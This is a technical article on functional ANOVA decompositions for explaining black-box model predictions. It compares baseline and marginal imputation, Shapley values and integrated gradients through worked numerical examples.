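# Baseline, marginal and conditional functional ANOVA: how filling in absent features changes the explanation of a black-box model

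## How functional ANOVA splits a prediction into effects

Functional ANOVA (functional analysis of variance) is a statistical method for writing a function of several variables as a sum of simpler functions. The sum has a constant, a term for each variable, a term for each pair, and so on up to a term that involves all the variables. Statisticians and engineers developed the method to study experiments and simulations. Machine-learning researchers now use it to explain the predictions of complicated models and to work out why two explanations of the same prediction can differ.

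A black-box model is a function F that takes a list of numbers x = (x1, ..., xd), called features, and returns a prediction F(x) by a computation too large or complicated for a person to follow. A model that estimates the rent of a flat might use floor area, number of rooms and distance from the city centre as features. An attribution is a score for each feature that measures how much it contributed to the prediction. For instance, floor area might account for 300 euros of an estimated rent of 1,100. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, list trust, debugging and deployment as areas where opaque models cause problems. Many of the remedies that researchers have proposed are attributions.

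To say what floor area contributed, we have to compare the prediction with what the model would have returned if floor area were missing. But most prediction functions require a value for every feature that was present in training (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2022, *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*). The leave-one-covariate-out method trains a new model without the feature, but its scores describe how useful the feature is for training models of that type, rather than how one particular trained model uses it (Gevaert and Saeys). To explain a particular trained model, we have to leave it unchanged and fill in a value for the missing feature.

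### The restricted prediction

Take any subset S of the features. The features in S are present and keep their observed values, while all the others are absent. An imputation is a rule that supplies values for the absent ones. The restricted prediction is the model's average output under that rule:

F_S(x) = average of F(x_S, X_−S)

Here x_S stands for the observed values of the present features and X_−S for the imputed values of the absent ones. When S is empty, every feature is absent and F_∅ is a constant. When S contains all d features, there is nothing to impute, so the restricted prediction is the ordinary prediction F(x).

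The literature mostly uses three imputations. The analyst can set absent features to a fixed baseline, draw them from their joint distribution ignoring the present features, or draw them from their distribution given the present features. The construction below works the same way for all three.

### From restricted predictions to effects

Restricted predictions overlap, which makes them awkward to read as contributions. F_12, the restricted prediction with features 1 and 2 present, already contains whatever feature 1 does alone. Functional ANOVA removes the overlap by subtraction, starting from the smallest subsets:

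f_∅ = F_∅

f_1(x) = F_1(x) − f_∅

f_12(x) = F_12(x) − f_1(x) − f_2(x) − f_∅

In general, the effect of a subset S is its restricted prediction minus the effects of all smaller subsets inside it:

f_S(x) = F_S(x) − Σ f_T(x), summed over all proper subsets T of S

The effect of a single feature is a main effect, and the effect of two or more is an interaction effect. A positive interaction between two features means that the pair raises the prediction by more than the sum of their main effects.

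It is also possible to skip the recursion and compute any effect from the restricted predictions alone. Substituting the first two lines above into the third gives f_12 = F_12 − F_1 − F_2 + F_∅, and the same pattern of alternating signs holds for every subset:

f_S(x) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) F_T(x), summed over all subsets T of S, including S itself

where |S| is the number of features in S. For three features this is f_123 = F_123 − F_12 − F_13 − F_23 + F_1 + F_2 + F_3 − F_∅. To check the formula, add up the effects of all subsets of S. Each restricted prediction F_U with U smaller than S turns up in that sum equally often with a plus and with a minus, so it cancels, and only F_S remains. Mathematicians know this step as Möbius inversion. In cooperative game theory, the study of how players share a joint payoff, the resulting f_S is a Harsanyi dividend.

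The effects always add up to the prediction F(x), because the recursion defines the effect of the full set of features as F(x) minus all the other effects. This holds for any data and any imputation method.

### A worked example

Consider a model with two features,

F(x) = 2x1 + x2 + x1x2,

and a single case to explain, x = (2, 1), where F = 4 + 1 + 2 = 7. Both features follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The interesting version of the example has a correlation of 0.8 between them, but the independent version is simpler and gives a reference point.

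Suppose the features are independent and the analyst draws each absent feature from its own distribution. If only feature 1 is present, the model's output averages 2·2 + 0 + 2·0 = 4, because x2 averages 0. If only feature 2 is present, the output averages 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. If both are absent, the output averages 0, because the product of two independent features with mean 0 also has mean 0.

| Subset S | Restricted prediction F_S(x) | At x = (2, 1) | Effect f_S(x) | At x = (2, 1) |
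|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| feature 1 | 2x1 | 4 | 2x1 | 4 |
| feature 2 | x2 | 1 | x2 | 1 |
| both | 2x1 + x2 + x1x2 | 7 | x1x2 | 2 |

The effects 0, 4, 1 and 2 sum to 7. The three nonzero effects match the three terms of the formula here, largely because the features are independent and have zero means.

A correct sum is not evidence that an explanation is good, because the interaction offsets any errors in the other effects. Suppose bad imputation gives F_∅ = 3, F_1 = 5 and F_2 = −1 at the same point. The effects become 3, 2, −4 and 6, which still sum to 7.

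### Every decomposition is a way of removing features

Gevaert and Saeys prove that no additive decomposition avoids the choice of imputation, provided "imputation" is defined broadly enough. They call a set of functions an additive decomposition if the functions add up to F and each depends only on its own subset of features. They call a rule a removal operator if its output does not depend on the features it removes, and if removing nothing leaves the model unchanged. Using any removal operators in the recursion above gives what they call the canonical additive decomposition. They prove that every additive decomposition can be produced this way, for some choice of removal operators.

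The harder direction of the proof is to show that every additive decomposition comes from a removal operator. Given any additive decomposition of F with components g_T, we can define the output with only the features in S present as the sum of g_T over all subsets T of S. This sum depends only on the features in S and equals F when S is the full set, so it meets both conditions for a removal operator. Applying the alternating-sign formula to it recovers the components g_T.

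Choosing a decomposition therefore determines what "missing" means, even if the analyst never thought about missing features. The theorem does not guarantee that this meaning is sensible. For example, one valid decomposition puts all of F into the interaction of all features and sets every other effect to zero. The matching removal rule outputs 0 whenever any feature is absent, and few people would accept that as a description of what a model does with partial information. Gevaert and Saeys list removal operators beyond the three imputations above, including retraining, uniform draws over each feature's range, and draws that follow from an assumed causal graph.

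### The Shapley value

A model with d features has 2^d effects, more than a million for d = 20. Most users want one number per feature, and the commonest way to get it is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For a prediction, the features are the players and F_S(x) is the payoff of the group S. Each feature receives its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in:

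φ_i(x) = Σ f_S(x) / |S|, summed over all subsets S that contain feature i

With three features, for instance, φ_1 = f_1 + (f_12 + f_13)/2 + f_123/3. In the running example, the two features split the interaction of 2 evenly, so feature 1 gets 4 + 1 = 5 and feature 2 gets 1 + 1 = 2. These values sum to 7, the prediction minus the constant F_∅ = 0.

An equivalent definition adds the features one at a time, in random order, and averages the change in the restricted prediction when each feature is added. If feature 1 comes first, it moves the output from 0 to 4, and feature 2 then moves it from 4 to 7. If feature 2 comes first, it adds 1, and feature 1 then adds 6. The average is (4 + 6)/2 = 5 for feature 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2 for feature 2, as before.

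The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only division that satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the total. A player who contributes the same amount to every group receives that amount. Relabelling the players does not change their shares. The shares in a weighted sum of games are the weighted sums of the shares in each game. These conditions determine how to divide the payoffs F_S, but not how to define them. Under the all-in-the-interaction decomposition described earlier, the Shapley values at (2, 1) would be 3.5 and 3.5, which also satisfy all four conditions.

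### What independence guarantees

Additivity holds for any imputation, but the properties that give functional ANOVA its name require further assumptions. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) state the standard theorem and trace it to the statisticians Wassily Hoeffding and Charles Stone. The theorem applies when the features are mutually independent and the absent ones are drawn from their own distribution.

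In that case, averaging any effect except the constant over one of its own features, with the rest held fixed, gives zero, so the effect's overall mean is also zero. For example, when f_12 = F_12 − F_1 − F_2 + F_∅ is averaged over feature 1, F_12 becomes F_2 and F_1 becomes F_∅, so the terms cancel. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) uses this condition as the definition and derives the formulas for the effects from it.

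It follows that different effects are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two of them averages to zero. Two different subsets must differ in at least one feature. Average over that feature first: the effect that contains it averages to zero, while the other effect does not change. Because the effects are uncorrelated, their variances simply add:

variance of F(X) = Σ variance of f_S(X), summed over all nonempty subsets S

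In the running example with independent features, the effects 2x1, x2 and x1x2 have variances 4, 1 and 1, which add up to the model output's variance of 6. Feature 1 alone accounts for two thirds of the variance, while feature 2 and the interaction account for a sixth each. These fractions are Sobol' indices, the standard measures of importance for simulation models.

Sobol′ illustrates these indices with a product of eight factors, one for each variable. Two of the factors range from 0 to 2, and the other six only from 0.75 to 1.25. The index is 0.329 for each of the two strong variables and 0.021 for each of the six weak ones. Together, the main effects explain about 78% of the variance, and the interaction between the two strong variables explains another 11%.

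Real features are rarely independent. For example, large flats have more rooms. If we keep the three functions 2x1, x2 and x1x2 from the example but give the features their correlation of 0.8, the interaction x1x2 has mean 0.8 instead of zero. The main effects have a covariance of 1.6, so they are no longer orthogonal. The variances of the three terms are 4, 1 and 1.64, which sum to 6.64, while the variance of the model's output is 9.84. The difference of 3.2 is twice the covariance of the two main effects, and there is no obvious way to assign it to either.

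Drawing the absent features from their distribution given the present ones does not fix this. Ferrere and colleagues explain that when features are dependent, the usual formula with conditional expectations no longer isolates pure interactions. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) credits Stone and the statistician Giles Hooker with making clear that orthogonality is a consequence of independence. Dependent features allow a weaker form of orthogonality, but this requires defining the effects differently.

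### Where the method came from

The analysis of variance, which began with a 1923 paper by Ronald Fisher and Winifred Mackenzie, divides the variance of a measured quantity among experimental factors that each take a finite number of levels. *Variance components and generalized Sobol’ indices* (2012), like most of the literature, credits Hoeffding's 1948 paper, *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, with extending the method from finite sets of levels to general functions. The 1948 paper is about U-statistics, which average a function over all selections of a few observations from a larger independent sample. Fisher and van Zwet, in their memoir *Wassily Hoeffding*, date the decomposition of an arbitrary function to an unpublished paper of 1961, so the customary date may be somewhat early.

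Ilya Sobol' arrived at the same expansion in a 1969 book on numerical integration, calling it "decomposition into summands of different dimensions". He published the sensitivity indices in 1990, with an English version in 1993. He later described the indices as more or less evident, and considered the real advance to be an algorithm that estimates them by random sampling. The algorithm needs only the model's outputs, so it can be used on a black box. Engineers often call the expansion a high-dimensional model representation, or HDMR, and other authors call it the Hoeffding decomposition.

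Stone's 1994 work already contained the weaker orthogonality condition for dependent variables. In 2004 Hooker used the recursive definition to look for additive structure in machine-learning models, still assuming independent features, and in 2007 he extended the decomposition to dependent ones. The Shapley value linked the decomposition to attributions. Art Owen used it in 2014 to divide a model's variance among its inputs, and in 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP, now a popular method for attributing single predictions. Herren and colleagues show that SHAP scores are equal divisions of functional ANOVA effects when the features are independent. They add in a footnote that the division into Harsanyi dividends is always valid, but that reading those dividends as functional ANOVA effects assumes independence, a distinction earlier versions of their paper had blurred.

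Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) use the name functional ANOVA more broadly in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*. They apply it to the output of the recursion under any of the three imputations, and call the results baseline, marginal and conditional functional ANOVA (b-, m- and c-fANOVA). Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) build on this scheme in *GRANITE*. They trace disagreements between attribution methods to how the methods handle interactions and how they handle dependence between features.

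Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the marginal and conditional decompositions coincide when features are independent. If the model is also linear in each feature when the others are held fixed, as in the running example, the baseline decomposition gives the same result when its baseline is the feature means. All three then give 0, 4, 1 and 2. When the features have a correlation of 0.8, the three no longer all agree. Feature 2 then averages 1.6 among cases with x1 = 2, but 0 in the data as a whole. To compute the model's output with only feature 1 known, an analyst must choose whether to draw feature 2 from those cases, draw it from the whole data or set it to a single value.

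## Baseline decomposition: absent features set to fixed values

The simplest imputation gives every absent feature a constant. The analyst picks a reference input b = (b1, ..., bd), called the baseline, and defines

F_S(x) = F(x_S, b_−S)

where b_−S stands for the baseline values of the absent features. The effects that follow from these restricted predictions form the baseline decomposition, or b-fANOVA. It is cheap to compute. There is nothing to average, so one call to the model gives each restricted prediction exactly. The marginal and conditional versions need a sample of replacement values for every subset, and Fumagalli and colleagues draw 512 of them each time in their experiments.

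### Effects for a linear model with one interaction

Fumagalli and colleagues derive the effects for a linear model with two features and an interaction, F(x) = β1x1 + β2x2 + β12x1x2:

f_∅ = F(b) = β1b1 + β2b2 + β12b1b2

f_1(x) = F(x1, b2) − F(b) = β1(x1 − b1) + β12b2(x1 − b1)

f_2(x) = F(b1, x2) − F(b) = β2(x2 − b2) + β12b1(x2 − b2)

f_12(x) = β12(x1 − b1)(x2 − b2)

The last line comes from expanding F(x1, x2) − F(x1, b2) − F(b1, x2) + F(b1, b2). The linear terms cancel, and the four remaining products factor into the expression shown. The main effect of feature 1 contains b2, so changing the reference value of one feature can change the effect of the other.

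In the running example β1 = 2, β2 = 1 and β12 = 1, and the case to explain is x = (2, 1), where F = 7. Four different baselines give:

| Baseline b | F(b) | f_1 | f_2 | f_12 | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 and 2 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 and 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| (3, 0) | 6 | −2 | 4 | −1 | −2.5 and 3.5 |

Every row uses the same model and case, but feature 1 is the main reason for a high prediction in one row and a reason for a lower prediction in another.

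Feature 2 gets zero in the second row because its observed value equals its baseline value. For any model, if x_i = b_i, changing feature i from absent to present leaves the input unchanged, so F_S is the same with and without it, and every effect that involves feature i is zero. The zero means that the case matches the baseline on that feature, not that the model ignores it. At x = (2, 1), the output still rises by 3 for each unit of x2.

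A baseline attribution therefore explains the difference between the model's prediction and its prediction at the baseline. Attributions of 5 and 2 explain why the prediction is 7 rather than 0, while 3 and 0 explain why it is 7 rather than 4. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sums up the role of the reference with the question "Compared to what?" and gives the example of the product x1x2 at (1, 1). Against the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2, and against (1, 0), feature 2 gets the full 1. Some users have a natural comparison in mind, such as the flat next door or last month's reading. For those who don't, a baseline may be the wrong tool.

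### The anchored decomposition

Numerical analysts call this construction the anchored decomposition and b the anchor. Kuo, Sloan and colleagues (2010) show in *On decompositions of multivariate functions* that any d commuting projections, one for each variable, produce a decomposition into effects. A projection here removes a variable from the function, and repeating it changes nothing more. Projections commute if their order does not matter. Fixing x_j at b_j meets both conditions, so the anchored decomposition belongs to this general family.

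The baseline decomposition never produces an interaction that is absent from the model. Suppose F is the sum of one function that does not use x1 and another that does not use x2. Then f_12 is zero for any baseline and any data, because its four restricted predictions cancel.

In numerical work, the aim is usually to approximate a function of many variables that is slow to compute by keeping only the effects of small subsets of those variables. Zhang, Choi and Karniadakis report in *Anchor Points Matter in ANOVA Decomposition* that the approximation improves exponentially fast for certain classes of functions, but that its error depends strongly on the anchor. They develop a theory for choosing the best anchor and test the approach on problems with up to 500 dimensions.

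In the running example, dropping the interaction leaves an error of (x1 − b1)(x2 − b2), which also depends on the anchor b. With a correlation of 0.8, the mean square of this error over the data is 2.28 for b = (0, 0) and 8.48 for b = (1, 1). Its minimum is 1.92, at about (0.77, −0.77) and (−0.77, 0.77), which are combinations that rarely occur in the data. The best anchor for approximation therefore need not be a sensible reference for an explanation, so an analyst who wants an explanation cannot choose the anchor just by minimizing this error.

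### Taylor terms and integrated gradients

A Taylor series writes a smooth function as a sum of terms, each a constant times powers of the distances x_i − b_i. Around b = (1, 1) the running example becomes

F(x) = 4 + 3(x1 − 1) + 2(x2 − 1) + (x1 − 1)(x2 − 1)

These four terms are the constant, the two main effects and the interaction of the baseline decomposition with that b. Fumagalli and colleagues prove more generally that whenever a Taylor series around b represents F, the effect f_S is the sum of all terms that contain exactly the features in S.

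This holds because setting an absent feature to b_i makes x_i − b_i zero, which removes every term that contains it. F_S therefore keeps only the terms built from features in S, and subtracting the effects of the proper subsets of S leaves the terms that contain every feature in S. Deng and colleagues had already studied these terms as "Taylor interactions" in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023). Decision trees and other models with jumps have no such Taylor series, but their baseline effects still exist because they are defined using only model outputs.

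The theorem allows a direct comparison between the Shapley value and integrated gradients, an attribution method for neural networks that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017. Integrated gradients moves the input in a straight line from b to x and averages the slope of the output along the way:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − b_i) × average of ∂F/∂x_i at b + α(x − b), for α from 0 to 1

Like the Shapley values, these attributions sum to F(x) − F(b). They divide an interaction according to the powers of its features. Suppose x_i − b_i has power κ_i in a Taylor term whose powers sum to K. At the fraction α of the way along the line, the term's slope with respect to x_i, multiplied by x_i − b_i, is κ_i α^(K−1) times the term's value at x. Averaging over α gives feature i the fraction κ_i/K of the term, as Deng and colleagues prove. The Shapley value gives every feature in the term the same share,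 whatever its power.

In the running example, both powers in x1x2 are 1, so with b = (0, 0) integrated gradients and Shapley values both give 5 for feature 1 and 2 for feature 2. If the interaction is x1²x2 instead, which equals 4 at (2, 1), the two methods differ. Integrated gradients gives two thirds of the 4 to feature 1 and one third to feature 2, for totals of about 6.67 and 2.33. The Shapley values are 6 and 3.

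Neither split is an error. They differ because the Shapley value depends only on the model's outputs at inputs that take each feature's value from x or b, while integrated gradients depends on the model's slopes along the straight line from b to x, and hence on the scale of each feature. If the model took x1² as its input instead of x1, the Shapley values would still be 6 and 3, and integrated gradients would give the same values.

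A cruder method, gradient × input, uses only the slope at x, so it counts each Taylor term κ_i times. In the original example it gives 6 and 3, which add up to 9 instead of the prediction of 7 because it counts the interaction twice.

Integrated gradients is popular for images mainly because it requires relatively little computation. An exact Shapley value needs 2^d model calls for d features, which is infeasible when the features are pixels. Computing a few hundred gradients along the line from the baseline to the input is usually practical.

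### The usual baselines

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) examines the choice of baseline for image classifiers, using integrated gradients and the Inception V4 network. Its evidence is mostly pictures and thought experiments, but most of the problems it describes follow from the arithmetic above and apply to other baseline methods too.

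**Zero** was the common default. It works if zero means "none", but many features have no value that means this. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a health model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a zero baseline, a patient with a reading of 0 would get no attribution for blood sugar, although that reading would be fatal. Attributions for patients with normal readings would be little more useful, because the method compares them with a reading no living patient could have. For images, zero means black, so black pixels get no credit even when they make up the object, as with much of a killer whale. Any other constant colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour.

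**The mean** avoids extreme values, and Fumagalli and colleagues use each feature's mean for tabular data. A feature at its mean gets no attribution, so a flat of exactly average size gets none for size. The mean can also be a value that no real case has, such as 2.6 rooms. Sarpong and Commey point out that the mean of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is a uniform grey image.

A blurred copy of the image removes detail while keeping the broad layout, which is close to what people mean by missing visual information. But a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes under blurring, so it may get little credit, and the explanation emphasises edges and fine texture. Sturmfels and colleagues also try moving every pixel as far as possible from its observed value. No pixel then matches the baseline, but the baseline still contains a lot of information about the original image.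 Random noise contains none, though some of its pixels match the original by chance. Averaging over many noise baselines remedies this.

**A mask token** is the usual choice for text. Each absent word is replaced with a special symbol or a placeholder word. A sentence of only placeholders may not be neutral. For example, one sentiment model that Fumagalli and colleagues examined scored such a sentence at about 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

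### Missingness bias

More recent work measures how much the filler itself distorts a model's output. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant regions, even though the tumour is still visible. This systematic shift towards "healthy", called missingness bias, occurs even when the patches avoid the centre of the image, where tumours are most likely. An attribution based on these outputs can credit an empty corner of the scan just because restoring it makes the image look like an ordinary scan again.

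To measure the bias, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often a model predicts each class on intact inputs and on inputs with randomly chosen features replaced. Their score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of frequencies, which is zero when they match. They test eight medical datasets:

- three of images, with a vision transformer and black patches
- two of exam questions, with the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the placeholder UNKWORDS
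- three of tabular data, with the tree-based model XGBoost and mean values

The share of replaced features ranges from none to 15/16 for images and 9/10 for the rest.

On one of the image datasets, black patches produce a score of 0.170. If a model split intact inputs evenly between two classes, this score would mean a split of about 78 to 22 after masking. Patches in the dataset's average colour reduce the score to 0.097, which is better but still far from neutral.

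Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction called MCal. It keeps the model frozen and fits a linear map on its output scores so that the prediction for a masked input matches the prediction for the intact one. A separate map for each share of replaced features works best. The score falls to 0.009 on that image dataset and from 0.102 to 0.00002 on one of the tabular datasets. XGBoost can handle missing values natively, but doing so raises the score on that tabular dataset to 0.213. Retraining on masked inputs works very well for the brain scans, with a score of 0.0007, but the scores on the two sets of exam questions are still 0.170 and 0.152.

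These numbers are good evidence that common fillers are not neutral, but weaker evidence that MCal makes the restricted predictions correct. A completely masked scan gives a classifier no information, so its best guess is always the most common class, and the score would count this as bias. MCal's target is also the original diagnosis, even when the mask hides the tumour.

Sridhar and colleagues find that the correction improves explanations of the brain-scan model from both SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs on perturbed inputs. They test whether the top-ranked features alone preserve the model's confidence. But this test masks all the other features, so a model corrected for masking has an advantage regardless of the ranking. The improved explanations also describe the corrected model, not the original one.

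### Where correlation enters

F(x_S, b_−S) involves no probability distribution, so with b = (0, 0) the running example gives 5 and 2 whether the correlation between the features is 0 or 0.8. Correlation matters only through the choice of b and the mixed inputs this choice creates.

To find F_1, the analyst evaluates the model at (2, 0). If the features are independent, this is an ordinary input. With a correlation of 0.8, cases with x1 = 2 have an average x2 of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so only about 4 in 1,000 of them have an x2 of 0 or less. A model trained on such data has few examples to learn from there. Suppose its output at (2, 0) is 10 instead of 4, and all else is unchanged. The effects become 10, 1 and −4, and the Shapley values change from 5 and 2 to 8 and −1. Almost no predictions for real cases change, but feature 2 now seems to lower the output. In the extreme case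 that Sarpong and Commey mention, the two features are always equal, so every mixed input of this kind lies outside the data.

Integrated gradients avoids the point (2, 0) by following a straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), which stays within one standard deviation of the typical x2 for each x1. However, a line from an unusual baseline can begin far from any data, and the slopes still depend on how the model behaves just off the line.

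A baseline closer to the case also helps. With b = (1, 1), the decomposition needs only the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 1), both ordinary. But the attributions then account for only 3 of the 7 units of the prediction, and the other 4 are the model's output at the baseline.

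## Marginal decomposition: absent features drawn without regard to the present ones

A baseline explanation compares a case with one reference input. Marginal imputation compares it with many, because it takes the absent features from real cases:

F_S(x) = E[F(x_S, X_−S)]

Here E is the average over the joint distribution of the absent features. The values of the present features do not affect which cases supply the absent values. The effects that follow from these restricted predictions form the marginal decomposition, or m-fANOVA.

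To estimate F_S(x), the analyst needs only the model and a set of real cases, called the background sample:

1. Take the rows of the background sample, each with a value for every feature.
2. In every row, overwrite the features in S with their values in x and leave the other features alone.
3. Run the model on the altered rows.
4. Average the outputs.

Suppose the background sample for the running example has three rows, (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). To estimate F_1 at x = (2, 1), the analyst overwrites feature 1 with 2 in each row, which gives (2, −1), (2, 0) and (2, 1). The model's predictions for these rows are 1, 4 and 7, so the estimate is their average, 4. When S is empty, the analyst overwrites nothing, so F_∅ is the model's average prediction over the sample.

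With ten features and 512 background rows, all 1,024 subsets take about 524,000 model calls, compared with 1,024 for a single baseline.

### Partial dependence

Analysts have plotted F_S for single features since Jerome Friedman introduced the partial dependence plot in 2001. The plot shows the model's average prediction as one feature varies over its range and the others keep their values from the data. Fumagalli and colleagues note that this is the estimator above with one feature in S. A feature's marginal main effect is therefore its partial dependence curve minus the constant F_∅. In the running example, the curves are the straight lines 2x1 and x2, whatever the correlation.

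A model can use a feature even if the feature's curve is flat. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition of low dimensional structures*, decompose a model of bicycle rentals. The working-day feature has no main effect, but it interacts strongly with the hour. On working days the model predicts more rentals in the morning and fewer at night and around noon, and these differences cancel in the average.

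An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot shows such differences by drawing a separate curve for each background row. Each curve is a restricted prediction from the baseline decomposition, with that row as the baseline, and the partial dependence curve is their average.

### Marginal effects as averages of baseline effects

Overwriting a background row b with the present features of x gives the input (x_S, b_−S), which is the input the baseline decomposition uses when b is the baseline. For every subset S, the marginal F_S is therefore the average of the baseline F_S over random baselines. Effects are sums and differences of restricted predictions, and Shapley values are weighted sums of effects, so the marginal versions of both are also averages of the baseline versions. Merrick and Taly (2019) prove this for Shapley values in *The Explanation Game* and call the comparison with one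 row a single-reference game.

We can use this to derive the marginal effects for the linear model with an interaction, F(x) = β1x1 + β2x2 + β12x1x2. Its baseline interaction is β12(x1 − b1)(x2 − b2). Let the features have means μ1 and μ2 and covariance σ12. When b varies over the data, b1b2 averages μ1μ2 + σ12, and everything else averages as if b were the mean. The result is

f_∅ = β1μ1 + β2μ2 + β12μ1μ2 + β12σ12

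f_1(x) = β1(x1 − μ1) + β12μ2(x1 − μ1) − β12σ12

f_2(x) = β2(x2 − μ2) + β12μ1(x2 − μ2) − β12σ12

f_12(x) = β12(x1 − μ1)(x2 − μ2) + β12σ12

Fumagalli and colleagues obtain the same formulas directly from the definition. Apart from the last term in each line, these are the baseline effects with the feature means as the baseline. The last term adds the constant β12σ12 to f_∅ and to the interaction and subtracts it from each main effect, so the four shifts cancel when the effects are summed.

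In the running example β12 = 1 and σ12 = 0.8, so the shift is 0.8. The restricted predictions at (2, 1) are F_∅ = 0.8, F_1 = 4, F_2 = 1 and F = 7, which give effects of 0.8, 3.2, 0.2 and 2.8, in the same order. Each feature's Shapley value is its own effect plus half the interaction effect of 2.8, which is 3.2 + 1.4 = 4.6 for feature 1 and 0.2 + 1.4 = 1.6 for feature 2. The two values add up to 6.2, the difference between the prediction of 7 and the average prediction of 0.8.

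The shift arises because two absent features take their values from the same row and so stay correlated, which makes their product average 0.8. Once feature 1 is present, its value no longer varies with that of feature 2, and the average loses this 0.8. The main effect of feature 1 includes this loss whatever the value of feature 1, so a case with x1 = 0, exactly the mean, still gets a main effect of −0.8.

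### Joint distribution or product of single-feature distributions

An analyst can draw absent features without regard to the present ones in two ways, which researchers often confuse. The analyst can take all absent values from one row, which preserves the correlations among the absent features, or take each value from a separately chosen row, which also breaks those correlations and amounts to sampling from the product of the single-feature distributions.

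Papers use nearly the same name for two different distributions. Merrick and Taly call the product of the marginals the "joint-marginal" distribution, while Fumagalli and colleagues use "joint marginal distribution" for the joint one. Methods also sample differently. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, draws whole rows, while Quantitative Input Influence (QII), an earlier method that also uses Shapley values, draws each feature separately.

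The choice matters only when at least two features are absent. In the running example that affects F_∅ alone. With separate draws the product x1x2 averages 0 instead of 0.8, so the shift disappears:

| Imputation at a correlation of 0.8 | f_∅ | f_1 | f_2 | f_12 | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent features from their joint distribution | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.6 and 1.6 |
| Each absent feature from its own distribution | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 and 2 |

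The effects in the lower row match the terms of the formula, which makes them easier to read. But the constant is now the model's average prediction over artificial cases in which the two features are unrelated, rather than over real cases.

Merrick and Taly compare the two versions on a toy model that recommends an applicant to a moving company only if he is male and a good lifter. In their data, 90% of applicants are male, half are good lifters, and all the good lifters are male. For an applicant who is both, drawing whole rows gives attributions of 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting. Drawing each feature separately gives 0.075 and 0.475.

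The two versions differ little here, but both give lifting far more credit than being male, although the model treats the two features identically. Merrick and Taly consider this an artefact of the input distribution. It makes sense if we read the scores as a comparison with other applicants, most of whom are male, so that being male does little to set this one apart. The scores would be a poor way to judge whether the model discriminates.

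### Exact zeros for unused features and missing interactions

A feature that the model does not use gets zero attribution, because overwriting its value in a background row doesn't change the output. Merrick and Taly prove this for Shapley values under any fixed reference distribution. If the hiring model used only whether an applicant is male, lifting would get zero even if the two features were strongly correlated.

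An additive model, which is a sum of functions of single features, also has no marginal interactions. Marginal interactions are averages of baseline interactions, and an additive model's baseline interactions are all zero.

However, the effects no longer average to zero over the data, as they do when features are independent. In the running example, f_1 = 2x1 − 0.8 has a mean of −0.8 and f_12 = x1x2 + 0.8 has a mean of 1.6. Hiabu and colleagues found the condition that replaces zero means. For any set of features, the sum of all effects that involve at least one of them must average to zero over the joint distribution of those features, with the others held fixed. In the running example, averaging over x1 with x2 held fixed gives −0.8 for f_1 and 0.8 for f_12, which sum to zero.

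Hiabu and colleagues prove that the marginal decomposition is the only one that meets this condition for every set of features. They use its effects to recover both partial dependence curves, which describe the model as a whole, and SHAP values with marginal imputation, which explain single predictions.

Keeping the effects separate can show when they cancel in a SHAP value. Hiabu and colleagues use the model x1 + x2 + 2x1x2, with standardized features that have a correlation of 0.3. At (1, −0.7), feature 1 has a main effect of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The interaction is −1.4 + 0.6 = −0.8, and feature 1 receives half of it, −0.4. Its SHAP value is therefore 0, although the model uses the feature.

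The condition also makes it possible to remove a feature from a trained model by dropping every effect that involves it, which is the same as averaging the model over that feature's distribution. In a simulation by Hiabu and colleagues, salary is 1 unit per weekly working hour plus 20 units for men, and men work 40 hours on average and women 30. The median predictions for men and women differ by 29.79, and retraining without sex leaves this gap unchanged because hours are a proxy for sex. Dropping the effects that involve sex from the original model reduces the gap to 10.57, roughly the part due to hours. Hiabu and colleagues count that part as fair, which is a judgement about the causes of pay that does not follow from the decomposition.

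Computing all the effects usually takes too long, but it is feasible for tree models when each tree uses few features. Suppose a model is the sum of two trees, one that splits on features 1 and 2 and another that splits on features 3, 4 and 5. Treating the model as a single function of five features requires 31 averages, some of them over all five. Handling each tree separately requires only 3 + 7 = 10, over at most three features each. Hiabu and colleagues compute the decomposition exactly for XGBoost this way.

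### The background sample

A marginal attribution from a finite background sample is an estimate. Since it is an average of baseline attributions, Merrick and Taly can attach an ordinary 95% confidence interval to it:

average ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the baseline attributions) / √N

where N is the number of background rows. In the running example the baseline Shapley value of feature 1 is (2 − b1)(2.5 + b2/2). Over the data it has a mean of 4.6 and a standard deviation of about 1.9, so a random sample of 100 rows gives an interval of about 0.4 either side.

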